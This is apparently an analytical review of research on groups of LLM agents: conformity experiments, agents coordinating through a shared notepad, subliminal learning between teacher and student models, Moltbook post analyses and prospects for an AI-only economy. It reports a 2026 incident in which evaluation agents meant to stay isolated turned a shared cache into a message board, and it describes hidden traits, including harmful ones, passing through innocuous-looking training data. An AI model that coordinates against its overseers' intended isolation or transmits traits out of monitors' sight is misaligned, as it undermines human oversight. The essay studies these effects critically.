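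Some of these estimates rest on very few runs. The time that 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run. De Marzo told the journalist Esra Öz, for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026), that every model followed the same mathematical law. But according to the study's preprint, GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and went somewhat against the majority when the majority's lead was small.

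The claim that these agents coordinate "beyond human scale" is weaker than it sounds. It compares the agents' limits with Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 300 relationships. The researchers did not test people on the same task. A person who reads that 600 of 1,000 people chose "k", with no other reason to prefer either letter, could follow the majority just as easily without knowing any of them. As Öz points out, the experiment also left out most of what makes cooperation difficult, such as dividing up work and resisting a majority that is wrong.

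### Newer models, networks and incentives

All ten models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have no such limit. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement on six models with the same prompt. For Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, the majority force stayed high however long the list was. Itkin argues that the older models' limits come from misreading long lists. To test this, he added the exact number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, and its majority force no longer declined. The extra sentence also made the prompt longer, but a separate test in which the only question was which opinion was more common supports his explanation.

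De Marzo and colleagues, however, report that performance on simple counting tasks does not differ much between models or list lengths, and they attribute the decline to the social setting of the prompt. Itkin's experiment seems to be better evidence because it changes the information and observes the effect on the same decision, though he is an independent researcher and his paper is a preprint.

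His group limits can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because he sets the threshold at 1 instead of ½ ln N. For example, he finds that DeepSeek's majority force is about 1.9 at every group size and concludes that its group size has no limit. By De Marzo and colleagues' threshold, that force is enough for unanimity only in groups of up to about 45 agents. In a much larger group, about 97% would agree and the rest would keep straying. That is enough coordination for some tasks, such as making a word popular, but not for others, such as passing a rule that needs everyone's consent.

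Most agents will also see only some of the others' opinions, such as posts from the accounts they follow on a social network. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running on a small open model, Mistral 7B. The prompt told each agent to act as a social media user who wants to maximise engagement. It also told the agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and the agent then decided whether to share it too.

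The effect of the same fraction of contacts sharing a post depended heavily on the total number of contacts. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. An agent that saw 20 of 100 share it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Content mattered most when the social signal was weak. When one of three contacts shared a post, agents shared the one supporting gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three at most 23% of the time.

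These details determined how far posts spread. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong, and the errors were larger on networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. But when Baumann and Starnini measured single agents in every relevant situation, with 200 queries for each, they could predict how far a post would spread in the full simulation and how many initial sharers it needed to take off. Even surprising group behaviour can therefore be predicted from how individual members behave, if they are tested in the situations they will meet in the group.

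Agents can affect each other even when they cannot talk. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for games in which private and common interests conflict. In one game, each player can keep one unit or contribute it to a pot. The pot doubles, and everyone receives an equal share. Each player ends up with two units if everyone contributes and one if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only half of their own unit in a group of four, and about 3% of it in a group of 64.

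The prompts asked for either a collective or a selfish strategy, and players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copied the model and attitude of more successful users. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs were low. The payoffs reward free-riders more as the group grows, so this result is expected and need not reflect anything special about LLMs. It does show that testing an agent alone, or in a group of four, can mislead us about how a population of hundreds would behave.

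### Things left in a shared place

Ants coordinate by leaving scent trails that other ants follow. Biologists call this stigmergy, meaning coordination through traces in a shared environment. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested whether LLM agents would do something similar without knowing other agents existed. They had in mind a real case from July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's tests turned a shared software cache into a message board.

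Each run had four agents and a digital notepad where they could list, read and write entries. The prompt described the notepad as a place for the agent's own intermediate results. Two agents had simple problems they could solve alone, and the other two each had half of a calculation. In one run, one of these two agents had to add up the digits of 861298 and multiply the sum by a number called C_A, which it didn't have. The other had to find C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838, and multiply it by the first agent's result.

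Both agents looked at the notepad and found it empty. The first wrote down its sum, 34, and the second wrote down 39. When they looked again, each found an entry with the name it needed, and both submitted the right answer, 1,326.

To test whether the shared notepad made this possible, Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private notepad that looked exactly the same. This small removal test cut only the link between the agents. Both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs with the shared notepad, and in none with private ones. A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without seeing the original code, and got 47 of 50 with the shared notepad and none with private ones.

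The agents' success also depended on a clause in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting". With the clause, GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs. Without it, they did so in 1 of 50. The results were the same in both versions of the experiment. The agents still looked at the notepad once at the start, when it was empty, but did not check it again after their partner had written something.

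However, agents can read each other's entries without coordinating. In the run described above, the two agents with simple problems both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", and the second answer overwrote the first. When the first agent read the entry, it noticed that the number was wrong for its problem and ignored it. A count of how often agents read each other's entries would include this accident. When the researchers put the missing number on the notepad themselves, all four models they tested retrieved it, so the agents may have been looking for a useful number without knowing who had written it.

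SwarmWorld, a simulation by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT, lets agents leave working machines for each other. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), the simulation places hundreds of initially identical agents in a world with materials, where they design devices and write the programs that control them. The agents take on different roles, such as explorer, builder and caretaker, without being assigned them. They discover useful devices mostly by coming across them rather than hearing about them from other agents, and they can copy or rerun another agent's program. The simulator then removes the agents and tests whether the devices keep working under new disturbances.

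Agents that shared a world produced a wider and more robust range of technology than agents that worked alone. But the best device from many isolated attempts was about as good as the best one from a shared world. This comparison matters because 200 agents make many attempts and should produce something good by luck alone. Sharing seems to have helped mainly with variety and resilience. Envisioning adds that the benefits of mechanisms for passing on culture depended on which outcome the researchers measured and over what period.

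In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents both a way to send messages and a shared store of text that gradually decays. The agents start each turn with no other record of what came before, so any culture they have must pass through the messages and the store. The decay creates a kind of natural selection, because text that agents copy or renew should outlast text they neglect.

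### Training one model on another's output

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed outputs that contained anything except numbers, then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose owls much more often than before. Number lists from a teacher without the owl instruction did not have this effect.

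A model uses the same parameters for many tasks, which helps explain the effect. For example, a model might have only two parameters, *u* and *v*, both equal to 1. It writes the number *u* + *v*, and the strength of its preference for owls is *u*. Raising the teacher's *u* to 2 strengthens its preference for owls and also changes the number it writes from 2 to 3. A student that starts with the original parameters is then trained to write 3. Training raises *u* and *v* equally, because they contribute equally to the number, so both end up at 1.5. The student's preference for owls has risen halfway to the teacher's, although none of its training examples mentioned owls.

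Now suppose the student is a different model, in which the number is *v* − *u*. Training it to write a larger number would lower *u* and so weaken its preference for owls. This matches the most important limit that Cloud and colleagues found, which is that the trait generally passed on only when the teacher and student came from the same original model or from very closely related ones. They also proved that if the two models start with the same parameters, a sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher, whatever that output is about. The proof covers one small step, while real training takes many larger ones, so the experiments are still needed.

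Cloud and colleagues also found that harmful tendencies could spread in this way, even after they had removed numbers with bad associations. Developers often train a model on the output of a related one, so the conditions are plausible. But the web contains text from people and many unrelated models, and we can't tell from an experiment with one teacher and one student how much of a trait would survive that mixture. The effect also appeared only when the student was trained on the numbers, not when it read them in a prompt, so we wouldn't expect agents that only exchange such numbers in conversation to pick up each other's tastes.

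In the earlier example of sowing dates, training on a model's output gradually erased information about unusual gardeners. Subliminal learning shows that such training can also pass on information that nobody intended to send and no human reader would notice. This makes it the hardest channel for people to monitor, although it also most clearly needs a person or company to set up the training.

### How much of this comes from people?

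People chose the models, tasks and stopping points in all of these experiments, and some of those choices strongly affected the results. De Marzo and colleagues stopped a run as soon as the group was unanimous, though their formula implies that some agent would eventually break from the consensus. The selfish players were selfish because they were prompted to be. The two agents that each had half of a calculation could find each other's results partly because the task instructions already included the names C_A and C_B for the missing numbers.

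When Abrahamsson and colleagues deleted the six words about checking again, communication between the GPT-6 Astra agents almost disappeared. By that measure, people influenced the agents very strongly. But the instruction only determined whether the agents looked again. No one told them that another agent existed or that the notepad would contain the missing number.

Accidental features of an experiment can affect its results as much as deliberate ones. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues argue in *Conversable Complexity* (2026) that a result counts as emergent only if it survives changes to incidental details of the software. This standard is hard for LLM experiments to meet. Abrahamsson and colleagues found that a model's measured behaviour could change with how strictly the program checked the format of its replies. Their main result held when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment, which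 makes it more convincing than most of the other results.

People may also have shaped how the agents react to each other. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, emphasise that LLM agents bring expectations about social behaviour from their training, unlike many earlier learning programs, which started from nothing. Human writing contains many examples of people going along with a group, so a model that predicts such writing well could be expected to do the same. On this view, a thousand agents that agree on a letter are partly reproducing human conformity.

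These experiments don't test that explanation, though it is plausible. GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned from human text, yet it did not reliably follow small majorities. The cause could also be the later training that makes models helpful, or the prompt, since a list of friends' opinions is the only information an agent has. Researchers could separate some of these causes by running the majority experiment on the same model before and after its training in helpfulness, and by replacing the friends' opinions with random labels.

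Even if conformity comes from human text, we can't necessarily use human behaviour to predict what the agents will do. We couldn't have predicted from what we know about people that Qwen groups would settle on "her" and Llama groups on "his", when single agents of both models had almost the same tendencies. People also wouldn't become fonder of owls by studying long lists of numbers, as models have. Baumann and Starnini predicted the spread of posts accurately by measuring the model rather than consulting research on human users. So people who deploy large groups of agents need to study those groups directly.

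This reply seems right to us, but it is about prediction. A group's behaviour can be impossible to predict from human behaviour even when the group depends completely on people. The navigation apps sent traffic through Leonia in a way nobody had foreseen, but they would still have stopped without electricity or drivers. The experiments also last for minutes, hours or a limited number of simulated rounds, which is too short to reveal the slow dependence Simon described.

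A better test of independence would let a group of agents form a convention and then change what the people around them do. Researchers could, for example, have human users reward a different word, or replace half of the agents with a newer model, and see whether the old convention lasted for months. Sites such as Moltbook, where AI agents post to one another, come closer to these conditions than a laboratory does, but it is harder to tell which posts people wrote or directed.

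## Do groups of AI agents on the open internet act independently of people?

Moltbook, a message board where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days, screenshots were spreading of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen, and soon afterwards called it "a dumpster fire".

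Several research groups have since analysed the site's posts. What their results mean depends on how a post gets there in the first place.

### How an agent comes to post

An agent joins Moltbook after its owner sends it a message telling it to read a file on Moltbook's website and follow the instructions. The agent then signs up and sends its owner a link, and the owner posts on Twitter to prove ownership. Moltbook's homepage lists these steps, and the software developer Simon Willison reproduced them on his blog.

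The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that stays active on the owner's computer and can carry out scheduled tasks. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent that joins Moltbook adds the site to its "heartbeat", a list of recurring tasks. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Moltbook's staff can therefore change what thousands of agents do by editing one file.

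The owner can also influence the posts, either by writing the file that describes the agent's personality or by telling the agent to post something now. Anyone who has the agent's API key, the password that a program uses to connect, can publish their own text under its name without using the AI. For a few days, almost anyone could do this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security firm Wiz found Moltbook's database open to the public, with the keys of about 1.5 million agents. The database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled those agents, an average of about 88 each.

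Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and said this would open new ways for agents "to work for people and businesses" (Fortune, 2026). A few days later, according to Digital Today, Moltbook changed its terms to make users fully responsible for what their agents do. In an internal post quoted by TechRound, the Meta executive Vishal Shah described the agents as "tethered to human owners". So each agent has an owner who answers for it, but that owner may not have decided what it posted.

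### What the timing of posts reveals

Li of Tsinghua University tried to tell from the timing of posts whether agents were posting on their own or at their owners' request. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, but its owner can ask for a post at any moment, which disturbs the rhythm. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap.

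Suppose an agent posts every four hours for a day. Its gaps are all equal, so the coefficient is zero. If its owner has it publish ten extra posts, six minutes apart, after one of its regular posts, the coefficient rises to about 1.2. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced, and left those in between unclassified. He used only posts because agents may comment at irregular times when others mention them.

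By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents that posted at least five times in the site's first two weeks were autonomous, and 54.8% were human-influenced. The 82% of authors that posted less often could not be classified. The autonomous agents posted about twice as often as the human-influenced ones, so they probably wrote more than 15.3% of the posts.

Li also looked for other signs of human direction, such as advertising, phrases suggesting that an agent had completed an assignment, and owners whose Twitter accounts had no followers. These signs had almost no association with irregular timing, although we would expect them to occur together if they all reflected human influence. Li concludes that timing and the other signs capture different kinds of influence, which is possible, since an owner can set an agent to advertise a coin every four hours. But we would expect the same result if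 timing did not measure human influence at all.

The main check on the method therefore comes from an unplanned outage. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were actively running the agents with irregular timing.

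The shutdown weakens this check because it makes regular agents look irregular. An agent that posted every four hours before and after the shutdown, with no human prompting, would have one gap of about 48 hours. If its record also had 20 four-hour gaps, its coefficient of variation would be about 1.5, and even over the full two weeks it would be about 1.1. Under Li's threshold, the agent would count as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. The agents that returned first had probably posted before the shutdown, so their records would include the long gap, unlike those of agents that joined later.

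Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The 36.9% does not match the 54.8% that Li reports elsewhere, and he also writes elsewhere that the regular agents resumed posting before people re-engaged, which is the opposite order. In the days just after the restart, which exclude the long gap, 47.9% of agents looked autonomous. Agents tend to look more regular over short periods, which may explain part of the difference. But the figure was only 9.2% in a similarly short period before the shutdown, so the first rush of posts was probably unusually irregular, whatever the cause.

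Irregular timing may come from software. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the most active agents that were still posting at the end of their 40 days of data. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, yet their median gaps were under four minutes, and many were under one. Few people could keep that up by hand. These figures include comments, so they don't test Li's classification directly, but they show that irregular timing need not come from a person. A laptop that goes to sleep would also disrupt an agent's timing. Conversely, a person can put a manifesto in an agent's personality file, and the agent may then publish versions of it on a regular schedule.

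Li's 54.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how many agents people were directing. The comments contain better evidence of human manipulation. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's first dataset, and posted almost all of theirs on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one person ran all four. Their comments were unusually varied, so there may have been several operators, but either way somebody seems to have set up software to flood the site.

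### Where the viral posts came from

Li traced six themes that had made the news by finding the first post about each and checking how regularly its author posted. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents that posted irregularly. The first anti-human post came from an agent in the unclassified middle range. Li could not explain the other two themes by timing. He attributes the habit of calling an owner "my human" to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with, but he found no explanation for the claims about a secret language.

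Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this is not surprising because so few agents were in that category. If each of the four themes with classifiable timing had begun with an agent picked at random, there would still be about a 51% chance that none of those four agents was clearly autonomous.

Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, which Li takes as evidence that people had been promoting them. However, all six themes declined. "My human" fell from 17.2% to 4.4%, which Li attributes to a disruption to the platform's suggestions rather than to absent owners. Interest in news also fades over time, and advertising's share of posts rose after the restart, which reduced the share of everything else.

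Better evidence comes from people who investigated individual posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose work Li cites, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on Moltbook. According to TechRadar, CNBC reported that people seemed to direct the posts explicitly. Li is probably right that people were behind much of what went viral, but his timing data add little evidence for it.

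A post can also come from human writing even if no person prompted it. Willison argued that agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. An agent following the suggestion in Moltbook's file to start a discussion about "agent life" could easily produce a speech about machine consciousness, because people have written so many of them. The agents that followed majorities in the laboratory may likewise have learned conformity from human text.

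The viral themes were not typical of the site. According to a New York Times report in The Indian Express, the most popular threads were highly technical, on topics such as software bugs and what agents have permission to access.

### Do the agents change one another?

The agents rarely held conversations, through which they could have developed a society of their own even if people started most discussions. When one agent commented on another's post, the second hardly ever commented on the first's. The rate of reciprocity was 1.1% in Li's data, 3.3% in Zerhoudi and colleagues' and 2.9% in *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Zerhoudi and colleagues cite rates of 22% to 60% on human platforms. They also found that 91% of the agents that started threads never commented in them.

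The site's design partly explains this. In Li's data, 86% of first contacts between two agents happened because one came across a new post in its feed. With tens of thousands of agents posting, the same two would rarely meet again by chance.

Feng and colleagues nevertheless find signs that agents respond to each other. They followed 148,335 agents for a month, during which posts about mbc-20, a scheme for creating and trading tokens on Moltbook, flooded the site. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of these posts, 96% of the day's total. In communities devoted to other subjects, they found 886 posts discussing the flood in ordinary language, of which 305 were complaints, including one that there were "zero actual conversations".

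Feng and colleagues call this norm enforcement. The complaints are good evidence that agents noticed what others were doing and wrote about it. But people usually enforce a norm by making the offender stop or face some consequence, and we can't tell from the number of complaints whether either happened.

They also find that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post than before it. The agents may have been responding to the upvotes, or agents that posted for longer may have had more chances to become popular. If early posts received more votes because the site was less crowded, most of an agent's posts would come after its most upvoted one anyway. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving extra votes to randomly chosen posts and comparing what their authors did next.

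Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, use a stricter standard, counting an agent as socialised only if sustained contact with other agents changes its behaviour more than it would have changed anyway. They conclude that socialisation did not occur by this standard. Agents adapted very little to votes or to the agents they interacted with, and none had a lasting influence over the others. The average content of the site's posts settled quickly, but individual posts remained very different from each other.

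The two studies mostly measure different things. An agent can post twice as often after a success and still write about the same subjects as before. The studies come closer to conflicting on content, because Feng and colleagues report that agents' posts moved away from their stated interests after a popular post. But they also found that agents drifted this way as time passed. Over the first week, the average similarity between an agent's output and its self-description fell from 0.509 to 0.476. Some of the drift after a popular post may be this general drift over time, which Li and colleagues' definition would exclude.

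Those stated interests were a poor predictor of what the agents posted. Feng and colleagues set the threshold for a match so that 5% of random pairings of posts and agents would pass, and only 5.8% of the real pairings did.

Neither study separates what agents do from what their owners tell them to do. If an owner saw a post succeed and asked for more like it, the response to the reward was partly the owner's. If an owner told an agent to write only about cryptocurrency, its failure to adapt would reflect that instruction. The token posts made up 57% of the posts Feng and colleagues collected, not counting comments, and many owners probably set their agents to create tokens in the hope of profit.

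The same ambiguity affects the finding that Moltbook's overall statistics resemble those of human communities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. As on human sites, a few accounts produced much of the activity, and attention to posts faded with time. One difference was that upvotes grew more slowly than the size of the discussion. A few accounts would also dominate if their owners had programmed them to flood the site, so the resemblance doesn't show that the agents formed a community.

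The study by Zerhoudi and colleagues comes closest to an experiment, because they could see what happened when people changed the agents' instructions. They identified six such changes from archived copies of Moltbook's files. Limits on how often agents could post had an immediate effect. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. The daily number of posts halved after Moltbook redesigned the checklist in early March. Other events may have contributed, since no comparable group of agents kept the old instructions, but the repeated changes are strong evidence that people set much of the pace of activity on the site. In the laboratory, too, agents almost stopped communicating when researchers deleted one instruction, which told them to check the shared notepad again.

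They also found that over 80% of the links agents shared led back to Moltbook's own pages, and very few led to outside sources such as Wikipedia. Judging by links alone, Moltbook resembles one of Simon's blocks, with strong connections inside and weak ones outside. But it can still have a large effect on people, because information also leaves the site in other ways. Screenshots reached newspapers around the world, and agents published passwords, email addresses and cryptocurrency addresses that anyone could copy. Future models may also learn from the posts.

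### Coordination that nobody requested

On Moltbook, people had invited agents to socialise. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a contrasting case from July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another during an evaluation, but they organised themselves without being asked to and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

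This is much stronger evidence than Moltbook that agents can coordinate without people intending it. No owner was trying to make a post go viral, and the company running the evaluation wanted the agents to work separately. The coordination was also on a larger scale than in the notepad experiment, where researchers gave four agents a shared place to write.

But the agents were still pursuing a task that people had set. Students who secretly share answers during an exam are organising themselves against the teacher's wishes, but they would have no answers to share if the teacher cancelled the exam. Likewise, the agents' cooperation grew out of their assignments and depended on OpenAI's computers. We can therefore learn a good deal from the incident about how agents may pursue a goal, but much less about whether they would form lasting goals of their own.

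People can cause coordination without intending it. OpenAI chose to run many agents at once and gave them a goal. People also trained the agents, which may have made them persistent. Still, a company that wants to prevent such coordination has to do more than avoid asking for it.

### Independence of origin, operation and effect

Much of the disagreement about these cases arises because people use "independent" to mean three different things. Independence of origin means the aim or idea came from the agents rather than from a person's prompt or instructions. Independence of operation means the agents can continue without people directing each step or keeping them running. Independence of effect means the consequences affect only the agents.

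The second property has two parts, acting without a person's prompting and continuing to run without a person's support. A Moltbook agent can post all night while its owner sleeps, but it will stop if the owner shuts down the computer it runs on. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions did nothing in the last two days of the study's data. Some may have been between bursts of activity. But a scheduled agent continues without prompting, so many of the others probably stopped because their owners had switched them off or never reconnected them.

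A smaller gathering shows that agents can act with little supervision in an activity that people started. According to The Indian Express, while 22 technology founders and investors had dinner in New York, 14 of their agents held a discussion in a chatroom. The organiser, Dorothy Chang, limited it to 30 minutes and set rules about what agents could share. One agent challenged the others to name a decision they could make together without their owners. Chang read parts of the chat aloud to her guests, who mostly agreed with the positions their agents had taken.

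| Case | Independence of origin | Independence of operation | Independence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral themes on Moltbook | Low: people probably prompted or invented many of the posts | Mixed: agents could repeat a theme on schedule, but people could also post by hand | Low: the posts made international news |
| Routine posts on Moltbook | Low to moderate: Moltbook suggests topics, and agents choose the words | Moderate: nobody has to approve each post, but owners and Moltbook keep the agents running | Fairly high: most posts draw no comments, though some expose private data |
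| Flood of comments from four accounts | Low: somebody apparently set it up | Moderate: software wrote and sent the comments | Fairly high: it mainly affected discussions on the site |
| Complaints about token posts | Moderate, if owners did not prompt them | Moderate: the same as for routine posts | Fairly high: nobody has measured an effect outside the site |
| Chatroom at the dinner | Low: the organiser chose the format and her agent opened with a standard networking question | Moderate, for half an hour | Low: the guests discussed what the agents had written |
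| OpenAI agents in July 2026 | High for the coordination, low for the task | High from step to step, low for computers and power | Low: the agents' actions affected another company |

These ratings are judgements, and some could change with better evidence. For example, Moltbook could ask volunteer owners not to prompt their agents for three months, and could leave those agents' checklist unchanged during that time. If the agents developed new conventions and kept them, we would have good reason to raise the ratings for origin and for independence from step-by-step direction. Testing whether the agents could also keep themselves running would require the owners to stop paying for the models and computers, and the agents would need some other way to obtain them.

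## Could AI agents form an economy separate from the human one?

An economy is a group of people or businesses that trade with one another, and we partly choose where to draw its boundary. A baker, for example, belongs to the economies of a town, a country and the world at the same time. In a separate AI economy, AI agents would trade heavily with one another and little with people, much like one of the rooms in Simon's building.

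### Market size and friction

Adam Smith explained that traders gain from a large market because it lets them specialise. Someone alone on an island has no use for a full-time farmer, who would grow far more than one person could eat. A village can keep a few farmers busy, and a world of billions can support companies that make only parts for potato harvesters. AI agents would gain in the same way. An agent that designs potato harvesters has more customers if it sells to people as well as to other agents, so people and agents both have a reason to stay in one market.

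AI-run businesses need human customers less as the AI side of the economy grows. A parts maker that needs a million customers can do without human ones if there are already ten million AI-run businesses. The cost and delay of making deals may also favour separation. Two agents can exchange offers in a second at any hour, whereas a person needs time to consider an offer and isn't always awake to receive it. If agents find it much cheaper and faster to deal with each other, they will trade more among themselves and less with people, much as two countries trade less with each other after raising tariffs.

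The accounts might not show an AI economy separating from the human one. Suppose people own all the shares in a company whose agents trade a million times a day with other companies' agents and pay the shareholders a quarterly dividend. The accounts would count the company as part of the human economy, but almost everything it makes could be a response to demand from other agents. The shareholders' tastes would matter only when they spent their dividends.

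### Would anyone still hire a person?

Economists often reply that people will always have something to sell because of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in 1817. Suppose an AI can do 60 translations or 30 garden plans in an hour, and a person can do one translation or one plan. The AI is better at both, but it gives up two translations for each plan it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the AI's owner buys a plan from the person for one and a half translations, both sides end up half a translation better off.

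The trade creates a total gain of one translation. If arranging it uses up more than that, neither side has any reason to trade, despite Ricardo's principle.

A hypothetical example shows how this could affect wages. A business can hire either a person or an AI for a task. The person charges $10, and the business spends another $4 on coordination, such as explaining the job and waiting for replies. The AI charges $12, but coordination costs only $0.10. The total is $14 for the person and $12.10 for the AI, so the person would have to charge less than $8.10 to get the job. If the AI's price falls below $3.90, no positive wage is low enough to compete. At a price of $1, for example, the AI costs $1.10 in total, and the person would have to pay the business more than $2.90 to get the job.

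The AI's price may not fall that far. If computing power is scarce and the AI could earn $12 elsewhere, its owner won't rent it out for $1. An AI assistant could also make it cheaper to coordinate with people. If it cut that cost from $4 to $0.50, the person could charge almost $11.60 when the AI costs $12, and almost $0.60 when it costs $1. So comparative advantage gives us some reason to expect people to find work, but very little reason to expect the work to pay enough to live on.

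People can live without wages. Retired people already live on savings and pensions, and people who own land or shares in AI companies could live on the income from them. They would still be customers, which would help keep the two economies connected. But many people own very little, and those who own more would need their returns to keep up with the growth of the wealth that AI systems control. If that wealth grew by 6% a year and the wealth that people control grew by 3%, the ratio of human-controlled to AI-controlled wealth would halve about every 24 years.

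Governments could also reserve some work for people, for example by requiring a human doctor to sign every prescription. A rule like this works however cheap AI becomes, as long as the state enforces it and businesses can't move to a country that doesn't have the rule.

Some customers may also want a human to do the work. As Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, it is hard to imagine computing power replacing athletes, because human struggle and achievement are part of what fans pay for. This seems right, but such demand would connect the two economies only if someone who earns money in the AI economy spends it on human services. If people mostly sold performances, haircuts and companionship to one another, they would have a lively human economy that was still separate from the AI one.

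### How permeable would an agent economy be?

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, treats separateness as a matter of degree. It describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with each other. The more permeable the sandbox is, the more events inside and outside it affect each other. The paper also distinguishes markets designed deliberately from those that arise as companies adopt agents.

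In one example, two people's agents want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One agent gives way, and the other pays it in a currency made for agents. The first agent can later spend that money on something its user cares about more. The agents negotiate by themselves, but they are settling which person gets the accommodation.

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to form a highly permeable economy, one in which they trade freely with the human economy, unless people prevent it. Agents are useful to their owners because they can buy things from real businesses, so a completely sealed market would be worthless. A partly sealed one would need companies and regulators to agree on barriers, such as a special currency with limits on exchanging it for dollars. No single company can create that separation, because its customers would probably leave if its agents were confined to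 a sealed market while its rivals' agents could shop anywhere.

They also note that if an agent economy arose by itself and were fully permeable, it would amount to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy. On this view, a separate economy would form only through deliberate effort. The friction argument, however, is that agents might separate from people even if no one builds a barrier. Both could be right, because money and shocks could continue to pass easily between agents and people while the share of deals that involve a person shrinks.

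Permeability can let a crisis among agents spread to the human economy, a risk that Tomašev and colleagues illustrate with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US share prices plunged within minutes and then regained most of the loss. Regulators traced the start to a single large automated sale. Other trading programs reacted to the falling prices and to each other faster than people could step in. Although the programs traded mainly with other programs, the losses fell on the people who owned the shares.

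The crash is good evidence that fast trading among machines can go wrong before anyone can respond. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm to the wider economy, because prices recovered so quickly. Agents that bought food and hired staff could do more damage with a mistake that lasted just as long, because the effects could be harder to reverse than a fall in share prices. For example, if agents cancelled their orders for lettuces by mistake, a farmer might plough in his crop before they corrected it.

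### What agents bought from each other in 2026

Agent payments are easiest to count when they are made through x402, a standard that lets a program pay for a web page or data service as part of its request. The server replies with a price, and the buyer's program signs a payment. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger, and pays the transaction fee.

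*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the ledger of Base, one of the blockchains that x402 uses, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. It found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million in total, an average of about 32 cents each. Supporters of agent payments cite counts like this as evidence that an agent economy has arrived.

To find out how much of this was trade, Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from and where it went, checking whether it ever reached anyone outside the payer's control. They could not rely on the usual signs of fake activity, such as identical sums at regular intervals, because honest agents also show them.

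In 21% of the payments, money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. In another 64%, the payer and recipient belonged to the same cluster of wallets, usually because they had the same source of funds. A company that holds wallets for its customers' agents could produce the same pattern without fraud, but these payments are not evidence of trade, just as transfers between a firm's own accounts are not. The researchers could not link the recipient to the payer in the remaining 15%.

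The closed loops and self-payments accounted for 54% of the money, so at most $20.3 million went to independent sellers. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service in the main x402 catalogue. The true amount that went to independent sellers could be anywhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 100.

A person who controls both wallets can inflate the count by sending the same money back and forth millions of times, at almost no cost because facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees. The catalogue was also much smaller than it looked, since its 25,163 offers for Base led to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned at least $10.

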